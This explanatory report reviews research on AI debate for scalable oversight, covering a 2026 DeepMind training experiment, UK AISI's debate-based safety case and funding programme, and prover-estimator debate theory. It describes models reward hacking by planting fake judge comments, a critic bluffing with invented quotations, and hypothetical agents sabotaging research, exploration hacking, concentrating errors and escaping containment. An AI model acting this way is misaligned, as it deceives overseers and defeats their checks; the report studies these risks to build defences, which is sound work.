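The first of these newer experiments appeared in August 2026. Kenton and colleagues studied *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task. They trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not update during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

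One model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward was the share of votes that accepted her answer, and Bob received the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

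With Bob present, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. On problems kept out of training, that peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. A model rewarded for matching the known answers reached 77.3%. The share of the gap that debate closed was therefore

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%.$$

The gap was less than five percentage points to begin with, so peak accuracy rose by only about two points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the stability, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. They also estimated a 99.87% chance that debate's peak was truly higher, but warned that their method makes this figure overconfident.

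The experiment partly supports the old worry that rewarding a model for winning will teach it to deceive. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The team stopped this by limiting him to between 50 and 150 words. The team still thinks that debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge, and that the word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

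Telling Bob to be honest didn't help. In most runs the prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded and instead looked for skipped steps or quibbled about the wording of the problem, just as he did when told to attack. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she also learned to ignore the instruction and solved the problems, because that won more votes.

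The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob now bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate. Extra rounds had made no difference in the 2024 experiments, so rebuttals may matter mainly when the debaters are trained and the judge can't work out the answer alone.

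All of this concerns maths problems with a single correct answer. DeepMind wants to use debate for open-ended research and value judgements, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one. Debate also took longer to train. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but made slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth, even when the researchers rewarded this directly.

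Kenton and colleagues present this as a research experiment and don't report using debate in a released Gemini model. Shah and Farquhar described some safety work as reaching Google's products or internal systems, including detectors for misuse and monitors for AI agents, but they didn't describe debate this way. Google could have used debate without reporting it.

### Who continued the work

Kenton, Siegel, Brown-Cohen and Rohin Shah worked on both the 2024 and the 2026 experiments, so a small group at DeepMind stayed with debate for at least two years. Seven other people joined them for the second paper, including Harri Edwards, who had left DeepMind by the time it appeared. None of the experimental papers from this period lists Irving as an author.

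The theoretical work depended more on Irving. In August 2024, Shah and colleagues wrote that doubly-efficient debate still demanded too much of the honest debater. They mentioned unfinished work on this problem, probably an early version of prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate in 2025 with Irving, who was by then at AISI.

Brown-Cohen next improved on that protocol without Irving, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Brown-Cohen is the paper's only author from DeepMind, and the others include researchers from the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Berkeley. In the new protocol, Alice supports a claim with several subclaims. Bob can either pick one of them for the next round or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few false subclaims would overturn it. If he shows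 this, Alice loses.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published studies are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. The rule against sensitive arguments stops Alice from saying that only 50 studies support the claim, because a single error would then be enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find that error.

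Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the *fractional block sensitivity*, $\rho$, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If Alice's claim is false, Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, and so at least a $\rho^{-d}$ chance of picking a false one in all $d$ rounds. With $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, that lower bound is 1 in 1,024. About 5,000 repetitions would catch the lie with 99% probability, whereas a full check through five levels, with 99 subclaims for each claim, would cover about 9.5 billion subclaims.

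In this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The 2025 version gave a weaker guarantee that held only on average. But the new protocol covers the same class of problems. When a single false step makes an argument fail, $\rho$ equals the number of steps, and Bob gains nothing over checking them all.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. All earlier theory of debate had treated it that way. To extend debate to more problems, theorists may have to make assumptions about how people judge.

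## How did debate become government research at the UK AI Security Institute?

When Irving joined AISI in April 2024, its technical staff mostly tested AI models for dangerous abilities and checked whether safeguards worked. He had not joined to continue his work on debate. That work resumed about a year later, after AISI had begun to study how a developer could argue that a highly capable system is safe.

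### Why Irving joined AISI

Irving explained the move in an essay later in 2024. He worried that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He still thought many approaches could work given enough time, but all had conceptual or experimental hurdles left, many of which researchers had known about for years. Market pressure also pushed companies to put speed before caution. He wanted governments to understand the risks and help developers coordinate on safer choices.

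Irving also thought he could do more good at AISI than on a company's safety team, because few senior researchers did technical work connected to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. Safety research inside a company can speed up AI progress. Irving thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but he found them uncomfortable to live with day to day.

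While he was deciding, he asked what he would work on if others were already covering evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. By the time of the essay, he was working mostly on safety cases for loss of control over AI systems. He also advised on evaluations and diplomacy and joined the UK delegation at the AI summit in Seoul. The essay doesn't mention debate.

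### From safety cases to an alignment team

The argument in a safety case depends on how capable the system is. A developer can argue that a weak model is safe by showing that it cannot cause severe harm. For a stronger model, the developer can argue that monitoring and other restrictions would stop it even if it tried, an approach known as *AI control*. If a model is too capable for those restrictions to be reliable, the developer has to argue that it will not try to cause such harm.

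Irving worked through these arguments in roughly that order. In 2024 he, Benjamin Hilton and Marie Davidsen Buhl helped write a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Early in 2025 he and Hilton helped sketch a safety case that relied on control. Debate belongs to the third kind of argument, because it is meant to train a system to be honest.

AISI's priorities changed in the same direction. After changing its name in February 2025, the institute announced in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that it would carry out and fund more research on solutions. It expected control to stop working reliably once AI became too capable for human auditors. Debate came first among the existing alignment methods it wanted to improve.

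Jacob Pfau (2025), a member of the then-new alignment team, presented the team's plan in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. The team would sketch a safety case, identify its gaps, and pay outside researchers to work on them. Pfau used debate as his example but hoped that starting from another method of scalable oversight would lead to many of the same problems.

Hilton, Pfau, Buhl and Irving published the team's research agenda in May 2025. Of the four, only Irving had co-written the debate papers from his years at OpenAI and DeepMind. Hilton and Buhl had worked on safety cases before, and Buhl had also written about them with a different group in 2024.

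The agenda was the first of six posts that Hilton (2025) collected in *UK AISI Alignment Team*. Irving was an author of all six. Debate also had new staff in government: Pfau worked on three of the posts, and Simon Marshall joined Irving for one on the mathematics of debate. An important part of the theory still came from a company, as Brown-Cohen, the first author of the post on prover-estimator debate, was still at DeepMind.

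### Why the team began with honesty

The agenda first focused on using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems. UK AISI gave several reasons for starting with honesty. A deceptive system could hide information that people need to keep it safe, whereas people could ask an honest one whether a proposed action would cause harm. Honesty is also easier to define than most other goals, and people can sometimes check it. An honest system could then help with the rest of alignment research without sabotaging it, although it could still be wrong.

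The team wanted *asymptotic guarantees*. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some stated property if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and a large enough network. They are a compromise between tests on today's models, which may provide too little evidence about future ones, and a complete proof that a particular model is safe, which may be too hard.

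Debate suits this approach because its theory already describes what happens when both sides play as well as possible. A developer would still need separate evidence that training produces such debaters.

### An AI researcher that might sabotage its work

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving worked out what a developer would have to show to argue that its AI system is safe. They imagined a company using a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works as an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question and let it work for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. The agent returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

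The agent might sabotage the research by faking data, designing a misleading experiment or leaving a bug in the code. To prevent this, developers train it through debate to give correct answers. The safety case rests on four main claims.

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
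3. While the system is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$.
4. In this setting, errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim needs a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can reach the equilibrium, and evidence that training has led them there. One sign of this is that further training no longer improves their results. But results could also level off because a model is avoiding some of its best moves. Suppose Bob knows a strong objection to one of Alice's arguments but doesn't want people to learn about it. If he never uses it in training, training can't reward him for it. Buhl and colleagues call this avoidance *exploration hacking*.

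Buhl and colleagues had several ideas for detecting exploration hacking. For example, developers could freeze Alice and train Bob further to beat her. If Bob makes little progress, that is some evidence that Alice has not been holding back. But nobody knew how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, which they called a major gap. Their belief that it was the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium was "mostly a hunch".

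The second claim is hard to test because nobody can check the system's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure, $M$, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide every branch. $M$ would take far too much computation to run. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$, and then argue that $M$'s answers are mostly true.

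Obfuscated arguments threaten the proof, because the full tree would expose a flaw that neither debater can find. The authors hoped that prover-estimator debate, which they had not yet published, would solve this. But even the full tree could mislead, because in $M$ people judge only the small claims at the ends of the branches. A debater could define a word differently in two branches, which cross-examination catches but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

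Human judgement is another weak point. Random mistakes should average out during training, but a bias shared by the judges won't. Developers could run trial debates on maths problems and compare people's verdicts with the known answers, but people might make different mistakes on questions whose answers nobody knows. Because a model would stand in for the human judges, developers also need evidence that it reproduces their judgements accurately. Buhl and colleagues expected getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

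$M$'s answers must also be *stable*, so that small changes in the input probabilities don't change the outcome. The space for evidence on this point is blank. In prover-estimator debate, an unstable question gets no answer, so instability makes the method less useful but not unsafe.

The third claim relies on training the system while it is in use. Developers put every answer and action through debate and update the model at regular intervals. This works only if a few mistakes between updates do little damage, so the argument depends on the fourth claim.

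### How much harm the remaining errors can do

Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. Let $\rho$ be the most harm a single decision can do, $k$ the delay before the next update, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, is then at most on the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

The first term is the loss from correcting the model only after it has made mistakes, and the loss per decision becomes small as $T$ grows. The second term comes from errors that debate doesn't catch, and it grows in proportion to $T$. More training during use won't remove it, so the developer has to lower the error rate or limit the harm each decision can do.

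The developer also has to estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose it would take 100, and the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or ten errors per run on average. If the errors were independent, 100 in one run would be practically impossible. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and make 100 errors in the tenth, with the same average. The research agenda acknowledges that standard learning theory treats errors as random, whereas an advanced model might choose where they fall.

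The proposed setting limits this danger in two ways. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to spread a plan over several runs. Before anyone uses a paper, a separately trained "checker" version of the model debates it several times, and developers accept the paper only if every debate ends in its favour. But the agent might still interfere with the reset, or copies might coordinate without communicating because their reasoning is similar.

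The argument fails where one mistake could be catastrophic, because a developer can't wait for training to correct the system. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably fall into this category. They hoped that carefully contained earlier systems could do the alignment research needed to make later ones safe. They analysed only one of three threats in detail, sabotage through papers, and left smuggled code and the agent's escape for later.

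Honesty may also be too narrow a goal, because a paper can be accurate in every sentence and still steer its readers away from a promising line of research. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related objection that honest debaters can still reveal unwanted information through the transcript. AISI's team was already looking for a method, which it called *unexploitable search*, to stop a model from choosing among acceptable answers in a way that serves a hidden purpose.

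The sketch drew on comments from Beth Barnes and Brown-Cohen, who knew debate's earlier difficulties. It states that nobody could make a strong safety argument from it with current techniques. Its immediate use was to turn a general hope about debate into a list of problems that other researchers could work on.

### The problem lists of 2019 and 2025

Irving had discussed many of the same problems in his OpenAI talk in April 2019. The table compares them with the closest items in AISI's work.

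| Problem in the 2019 talk | Closest counterpart in 2025 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Are human judges good enough for debate to work? | Systematic human error, and how to design human input | The focus moved from one overall threshold to particular questions that people get wrong |
| What should a judge conclude if an opponent finds no counterexample? | Obfuscated arguments | Researchers had found a strategy that exploits the problem and had a candidate solution |
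| How can debate handle averages? | How accurately the prover must estimate probabilities | Newer protocols use probabilities, leaving a narrower question |
| How can debate use intuitions that nobody can break into steps? | No separate item, but the safety case lists it as a weakness | Little |
| Can proofs hold when part of the problem is a black box? | A post by Irving and Marshall, *The need to relativise in debate* | Little, since Irving already wanted this in 2019 |
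| How large is the honest side's advantage in experiments? | Tests of debate's effectiveness and stability, and of whether obfuscated arguments arise | Researchers could now use AI debaters as well as people |

The work on human error had changed most. The 2025 approach replaces a single threshold for judges with the assumption that people are wrong on a small, unknown fraction of questions. The protocol then checks whether errors on that fraction could reverse the answer. If they could, it reports uncertainty.

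The earlier contract passes if at most 20 clauses are ambiguous. If people misjudge up to ten clauses and call three ambiguous, the true number is at most 13, so the contract passes. If they call 15 ambiguous, the true number could be as high as 25, so the protocol should give no verdict. A developer would still have to estimate how often people are wrong, but wouldn't have to know which questions they get wrong.

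The black swan problem had also grown, because AISI's team had to consider an opponent that has found a counterexample and withholds it. This is also exploration hacking, and a better search for counterexamples wouldn't solve it.

Several of the newer problems concern training and use more than the debate itself. The team wanted researchers to train models to hold back during training, so that others could test ways of catching them. It also wanted methods for finding situations where a usually well-behaved model would behave badly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) later took a similar direction, arguing that learning should be central to any theory of scalable oversight.

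Other items were narrow enough to suit a specialist who had never worked on AI. A single wrong step can ruin a long argument, for example, so the team asked whether theorists could turn unstable computations into stable ones, as they already can in some mathematical settings. The team estimated that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment. One reader who didn't expect debate to succeed still thought many of the problems were worth solving for other reasons.

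Experiments have begun to address some of the items. Carro and colleagues, for example, found that judges who were very confident after a debate were more reliable, and that judges who began with less confidence gained more from it. These findings help in deciding whose judgements to trust in training, but they are little help in understanding exploration hacking or stability.

### The Alignment Project

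AISI then sought money for outside researchers, and on 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Each grant could be up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors could fund companies working on alignment.

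The fund was large for its field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. But another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had already put £59 million into its own programme, Safeguarded AI.

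Many of the alignment questions in the call for proposals concerned scalable oversight and debate. UK AISI explained that this was because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those subjects, and it warned applicants not to read the emphasis as a ranking of importance. Some questions for cognitive scientists, including whether training should give more weight to confident human judgements, drew on Irving and Askell's 2019 paper.

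Some of the fund's advisers shared this interest in theory. UK AISI published statements from Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, and Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, praising the search for provable guarantees. The board also included the cognitive scientist Marcelo Mattar, Yoshua Bengio of LawZero, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

Applicants had about six weeks to apply, until 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) describes how the institute shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding.

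By then the fund had grown to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that the 60 projects were in eight countries and that their backers included OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, UK Research and Innovation, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Some partners backed projects in their own country. For example, Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR supported four Canadian projects with up to $165,000 a year each.

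AISI's announcement doesn't break down the 60 awards by method, so it is unclear how many concern debate or its theory. It describes only three projects, none of them on debate itself. LawZero's project comes closest, with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. In another, economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study rules and incentives for AI systems, which overlaps with debate's aim of rewarding honesty. The third is about making the results of training more predictable.

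Another award went to researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, and pays for five people to spend two years studying whether models can detect when someone is testing them. The fund therefore supported much more than debate, and its £27 million is a poor measure of how much debate received.

### What a government could offer

AISI could bring together governments and rival companies, and pay mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists to work on problems its staff had identified. It could publish a method's weaknesses without affecting a product, because it had none to sell. Irving could also connect the research directly to policy, which was one of his reasons for joining.

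OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project (about £5.6 million, or a fifth of the project's total funding). OpenAI said the money wouldn't influence which projects AISI chose. It argued that independent researchers should explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans, while companies are better placed to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power.

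That division roughly matches what happened to debate. AISI produced the safety case and the problem list and raised money for outsiders, while DeepMind trained a model to debate. A company can also put debate into its own training process, which AISI can only recommend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight protocols like debate in production.

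A government institute can also be an unstable host for research. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that ministers created AISI without legislation and that its mandate changed twice in 15 months. No rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company refuses to give AISI early access to a model. The new emphasis on security didn't prevent the debate work, since the alignment team published its debate agenda after the institute had dropped "safety" from its name.

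In February 2026 the government promised a second funding round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

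## Does prover-estimator debate solve the problem that stopped the OpenAI work?

Prover-estimator debate partly solves the problem that stalled OpenAI's debate research in 2020, which was that some false arguments contained mistakes neither debater could find. It keeps a dishonest debater from winning with such an argument, but it also gives little credit to honest arguments that are just as fragile. This guarantee against dishonest wins is a theorem about ideal play. When two researchers at Harvard trained small language models on the protocol, the models did not learn to play it.

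Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind designed the protocol with Irving, who was then at AISI. The three published *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* in June 2025. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin later found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The corrected version, which adds them as authors, appeared in July 2026, after Irving had moved to Resolution.

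### Why shorter arguments bring the problem back

The doubly-efficient protocol of 2023 avoids obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to that work, explains why this may require too much computation. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps using shortcuts it learned in training, but an argument made of steps that people can judge could be too long for the system to write.

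Debaters could save work by arguing in the AI's own short steps and expanding only the step in dispute. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 more to justify to a person. Expanding one step gives about 2,000 steps in total, compared with about a million for expanding every step.

But Bob has to know which step to dispute. The post treats what the debaters have learned as a source that returns "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Alice can build an argument from questions for which the source always returns "I don't know", then fill in the answers so that exactly one is false, without either debater knowing which. Bob would have to expand all 1,000 steps to be sure of finding it, which eliminates the saving.

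One proposed remedy lets Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. He creates a related problem with a solution, called a *trapdoor*, that only he knows. If Alice's argument relied on factoring large numbers, for example, Bob could multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the result. This approach works for only some problems. In prover-estimator debate, Bob instead estimates how likely each answer to a subproblem is to be true, without having to solve the subproblem himself.

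### Doubting a conclusion without finding the flaw

A simplified illustration shows why probabilities help. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. Bob can't find a mistake, so he rates each step 99.9% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

Bob can therefore say that the conclusion is probably wrong without naming a faulty step. Alice can't easily prove him wrong, because almost any step she picks will be true and he has already rated it 99.9% likely.

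The real protocol doesn't assume that the steps are independent. Bob rates each subclaim in light of how the earlier ones came out, so he can express connections between them. If exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, every step is still 99.9% likely to be right, but the conclusion is certainly false. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, the conclusion is 99.9% likely to be right.

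The real protocol also works through an argument in layers. Alice splits a claim into a few subclaims, then splits one of those again, so Bob never rates 1,000 steps at once. His estimates are the basis for a series of bets, which Alice wins by predicting whether he is too high or too low. The judge does not accept or reject the conclusion by looking at a figure such as 37%.

### How the protocol runs

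Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. Both know a fixed rule that turns the answers to a claim's subclaims into an answer to the claim itself.

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no. Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random with that probability, and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
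3. She splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. After each one, the protocol draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and Bob takes the result into account when he rates the next.
5. The protocol applies the fixed rule to the draws and settles Alice's bet on the result.
6. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round, where she can bet against the probability Bob gave it.
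7. In the last round the claim is simple enough for the judge to check, and the judge's verdict settles the final bet.

In earlier recursive debates, the opponent chose which subclaim to attack, so an honest opponent had to know where the flaw was. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, makes that choice, which doesn't help her if she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself.

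The rounds count down from $d$ to 0. Let $a_k$ be Alice's bet in round $k$, which is $1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and $0$ for "about right". Let $p_k$ be Bob's estimate for the current claim, and let $m_k$ be 1 if the draws make the claim true and 0 if they make it false. Alice's rewards are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{opening:}\quad & r^{d+1}\ \text{if the draw matches her answer, otherwise } 0\\
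\text{round } k:\quad & r^{k}\,a_k\,(m_k-p_k)\\
\text{last round:}\quad & a_0\,(o-p_0)
\end{aligned}$$

where $o$ is the judge's verdict, again 1 or 0. Bob's payoff is minus Alice's total. The number $r$ is less than 1, so the stakes rise from round to round. If $r$ is one quarter, each round is worth four times as much as the one before.

Suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of only 0.3, and Alice bets that this is too low. If he then rates the subclaims honestly, draws from those ratings will make the claim true nearly every time. Alice gains about 0.7 times the stake for that round because his new estimates contradict his old one. Bob can avoid this by underrating the subclaims as well, but then Alice picks one he has underrated and bets again at higher stakes. Eventually Bob either contradicts an earlier estimate or has an estimate checked by the judge.

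### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice can earn a reward when she has a suitable argument. *Soundness* means that Bob can limit her reward when she gives wrong answers. In the appendix's corrected proof, the two guarantees are roughly

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{honest Alice, any Bob:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's payoff}]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}\\[4pt]
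\text{any Alice, a suitable Bob:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's payoff}]\ \le\ \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how fragile Alice's argument may be, and the protocol sets $r=1/\rho$. The margin $\eta$ is small, and Bob can shrink it by using more computing power. The completeness guarantee covers all but a small share of questions.

With $\rho=4$ and $d=4$, an honest Alice earns at least 1/1,024 on average. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 80% of that, plus the margin. Bob can't gain by lying to deny her the opening reward, because a complete lie would improve his score there by at most 1/1,024, and honest Alice's best play would then lower it by at least 1/256 in later rounds.

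An honest Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim that may come up, a condition the paper calls *provability*, and her argument must be stable enough. Bob's guarantee requires neither condition, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by choosing unstable arguments or subclaims that nobody can solve. When a true answer has no suitable argument, the protocol fails to reward it, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't reward dishonesty.

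The soundness proof relies on Bob giving probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. They only have to be good enough that no bet available to Alice gains against them on average, so Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

The proof constructs such a Bob by repeated correction. The procedure starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers, looks for a test by which Alice could tell Bob's estimates from the truth, and adjusts the estimates to reduce her advantage. After a limited number of corrections, no such test remains. Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

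The size of this Bob matters because the protocol aims to let an honest debater win without far more computing power than a dishonest one. The main theorem bounds it by

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{2q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the length of the question, $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split, and each unit of Bob's work may include a call to Alice. The exponential term arises because Bob has to represent a probability for each of the $2^q$ combinations of answers. With ten subclaims, $q\,2^{2q}$ is already about 10 million.

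The margin $\eta$ also has to be smaller than the reward it might obscure. If honest Alice earns 1/1,024, a margin of 0.0001 adds another factor of 100 million. Together the two factors multiply to about $10^{15}$, before counting $n$ and $d$. The appendix gives a larger bound, with $2^{3q}$ in place of $2^{2q}$. These are upper limits that ignore constant factors, and a trained model might need much less. "Comparable" computing power therefore describes how Bob's work grows with Alice's, and two equally large models may not be enough.

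The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate. Training is meant to reach an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. At such an equilibrium, Alice's error rate is at most a small multiple of $\varepsilon$, the tolerance used to define stability, if suitable arguments exist for nearly all questions.

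### When small errors change the conclusion

*Stability* limits how much small errors about subclaims can change the conclusion. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims, let $z'$ be answers drawn from Bob's estimates, and let $f$ be the rule that combines them. In the corrected version, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every error size $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[z'_i\ne z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every subclaim } i
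\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\Pr[f(z')\ne f(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

If Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most $\varepsilon$, his estimate for the conclusion is off by at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

The argument with 1,000 steps has $\rho=1{,}000$. If Bob claims that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, he is off by only 0.1% on each step but completely wrong about a true conclusion. An argument that needs only a majority of its subclaims is much less sensitive to small errors. With 101 true subclaims, Bob has to claim that at least 51 are false together to reject the conclusion. If he is off by 1% on each, he can be off by at most about 2% on the conclusion, so $\rho$ is about 2.

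The majority example also shows the flaw in the first version of the theorem. If 101 subclaims each failed independently with probability 1%, a majority would almost never fail. The original definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim given the results of the earlier ones, which in effect ruled out making many fail together, but the protocol doesn't prevent him from doing this. The corrected definition therefore limits his error on each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability and allows the errors to be correlated in any way.

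The July 2026 revision is inconsistent on this point. The main text still defines stability by the conditional probabilities and requires $\rho=1/2$, which would mean that errors shrink as they pass from the subclaims to the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, $\rho$ can't be less than 1 if the subclaims matter at all, because some set of false subclaims must then overturn the conclusion. Bob can give that whole set a probability $\varepsilon$ of failing together, which would put him off by no more than $\varepsilon$ on any subclaim but by exactly $\varepsilon$ on the conclusion.

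*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post published with the first version of the paper, gives an example of a stable argument in which Bob assigns each subclaim a 90% probability and should assign the conclusion, say, 95%. The conclusion can be more probable than each subclaim if the subclaims are separate pieces of evidence that rarely fail together. The paper proposes building such arguments by finding many independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement and taking a majority vote, a method John von Neumann used to make reliable machines from unreliable parts.

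The difficulty is knowing whether the evidence is independent. Ten studies that share one faulty dataset may look like ten pieces of evidence. The judge can't discover this by checking each study's conclusion without knowing something about where the results came from. If a developer wrongly assumes the evidence is independent when building the majority vote, the vote may give a different answer from the original argument, which makes this a problem of safety as well as usefulness.

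Code review is a more familiar example of what the protocol requires. Alice submits a large change to a program, and Bob suspects it has a bug but can't find one. She can answer his doubts with many tests that check the behaviour in different ways, so that no single test has to be conclusive. But if she has put all the logic into one giant function that neither of them fully understands, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she will struggle to show which probabilities are too low.

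### Barnes and Pfau on what the result settles

Barnes, who had found the problem at OpenAI and was by then at METR, commented on the 2025 post. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it. The July 2026 revision has the same title.

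Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team asked why she was not more persuaded and suggested two possible reasons. She might already have known that obfuscation need only be a problem for completeness, though the result would still be news to most others who had followed the subject. Or she might have thought that proving a small enough Bob exists was too weak a result to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that she had always considered it a completeness problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is difficult to do this without also ignoring honest arguments with the same structure. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post.

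Her reading fits the 2020 factoring example, where Barnes and Christiano pointed out that a flaw would be much easier to find in the honest proof than in the false argument. Barnes wanted a protocol that could detect this difference. Prover-estimator debate tests how easily an argument breaks, so it may give both arguments little credit.

The two sides agree on the theorem's basic limitation, since Brown-Cohen and Irving's post said they had not shown that most questions have stable arguments. They disagree about how much of the original problem was soundness. Before 2025, an honest debater might have needed exponentially more computing power than a liar to win a recursive debate. Removing that disadvantage is progress, even if the judge still can't recognise every honest argument.

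Barnes thought the remaining problem might be manageable if obfuscation is rare in practice, either because false arguments of this kind are hard to construct on demand or because true answers usually have short, stable arguments. She thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she also knew of likely exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any human translations.

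The other possibility is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw. If they would quickly have recognised a false step, the judge could trust a long argument even though one bad step would ruin it. The protocol would still leave out any of a model's knowledge that it can't support with an argument people understand.

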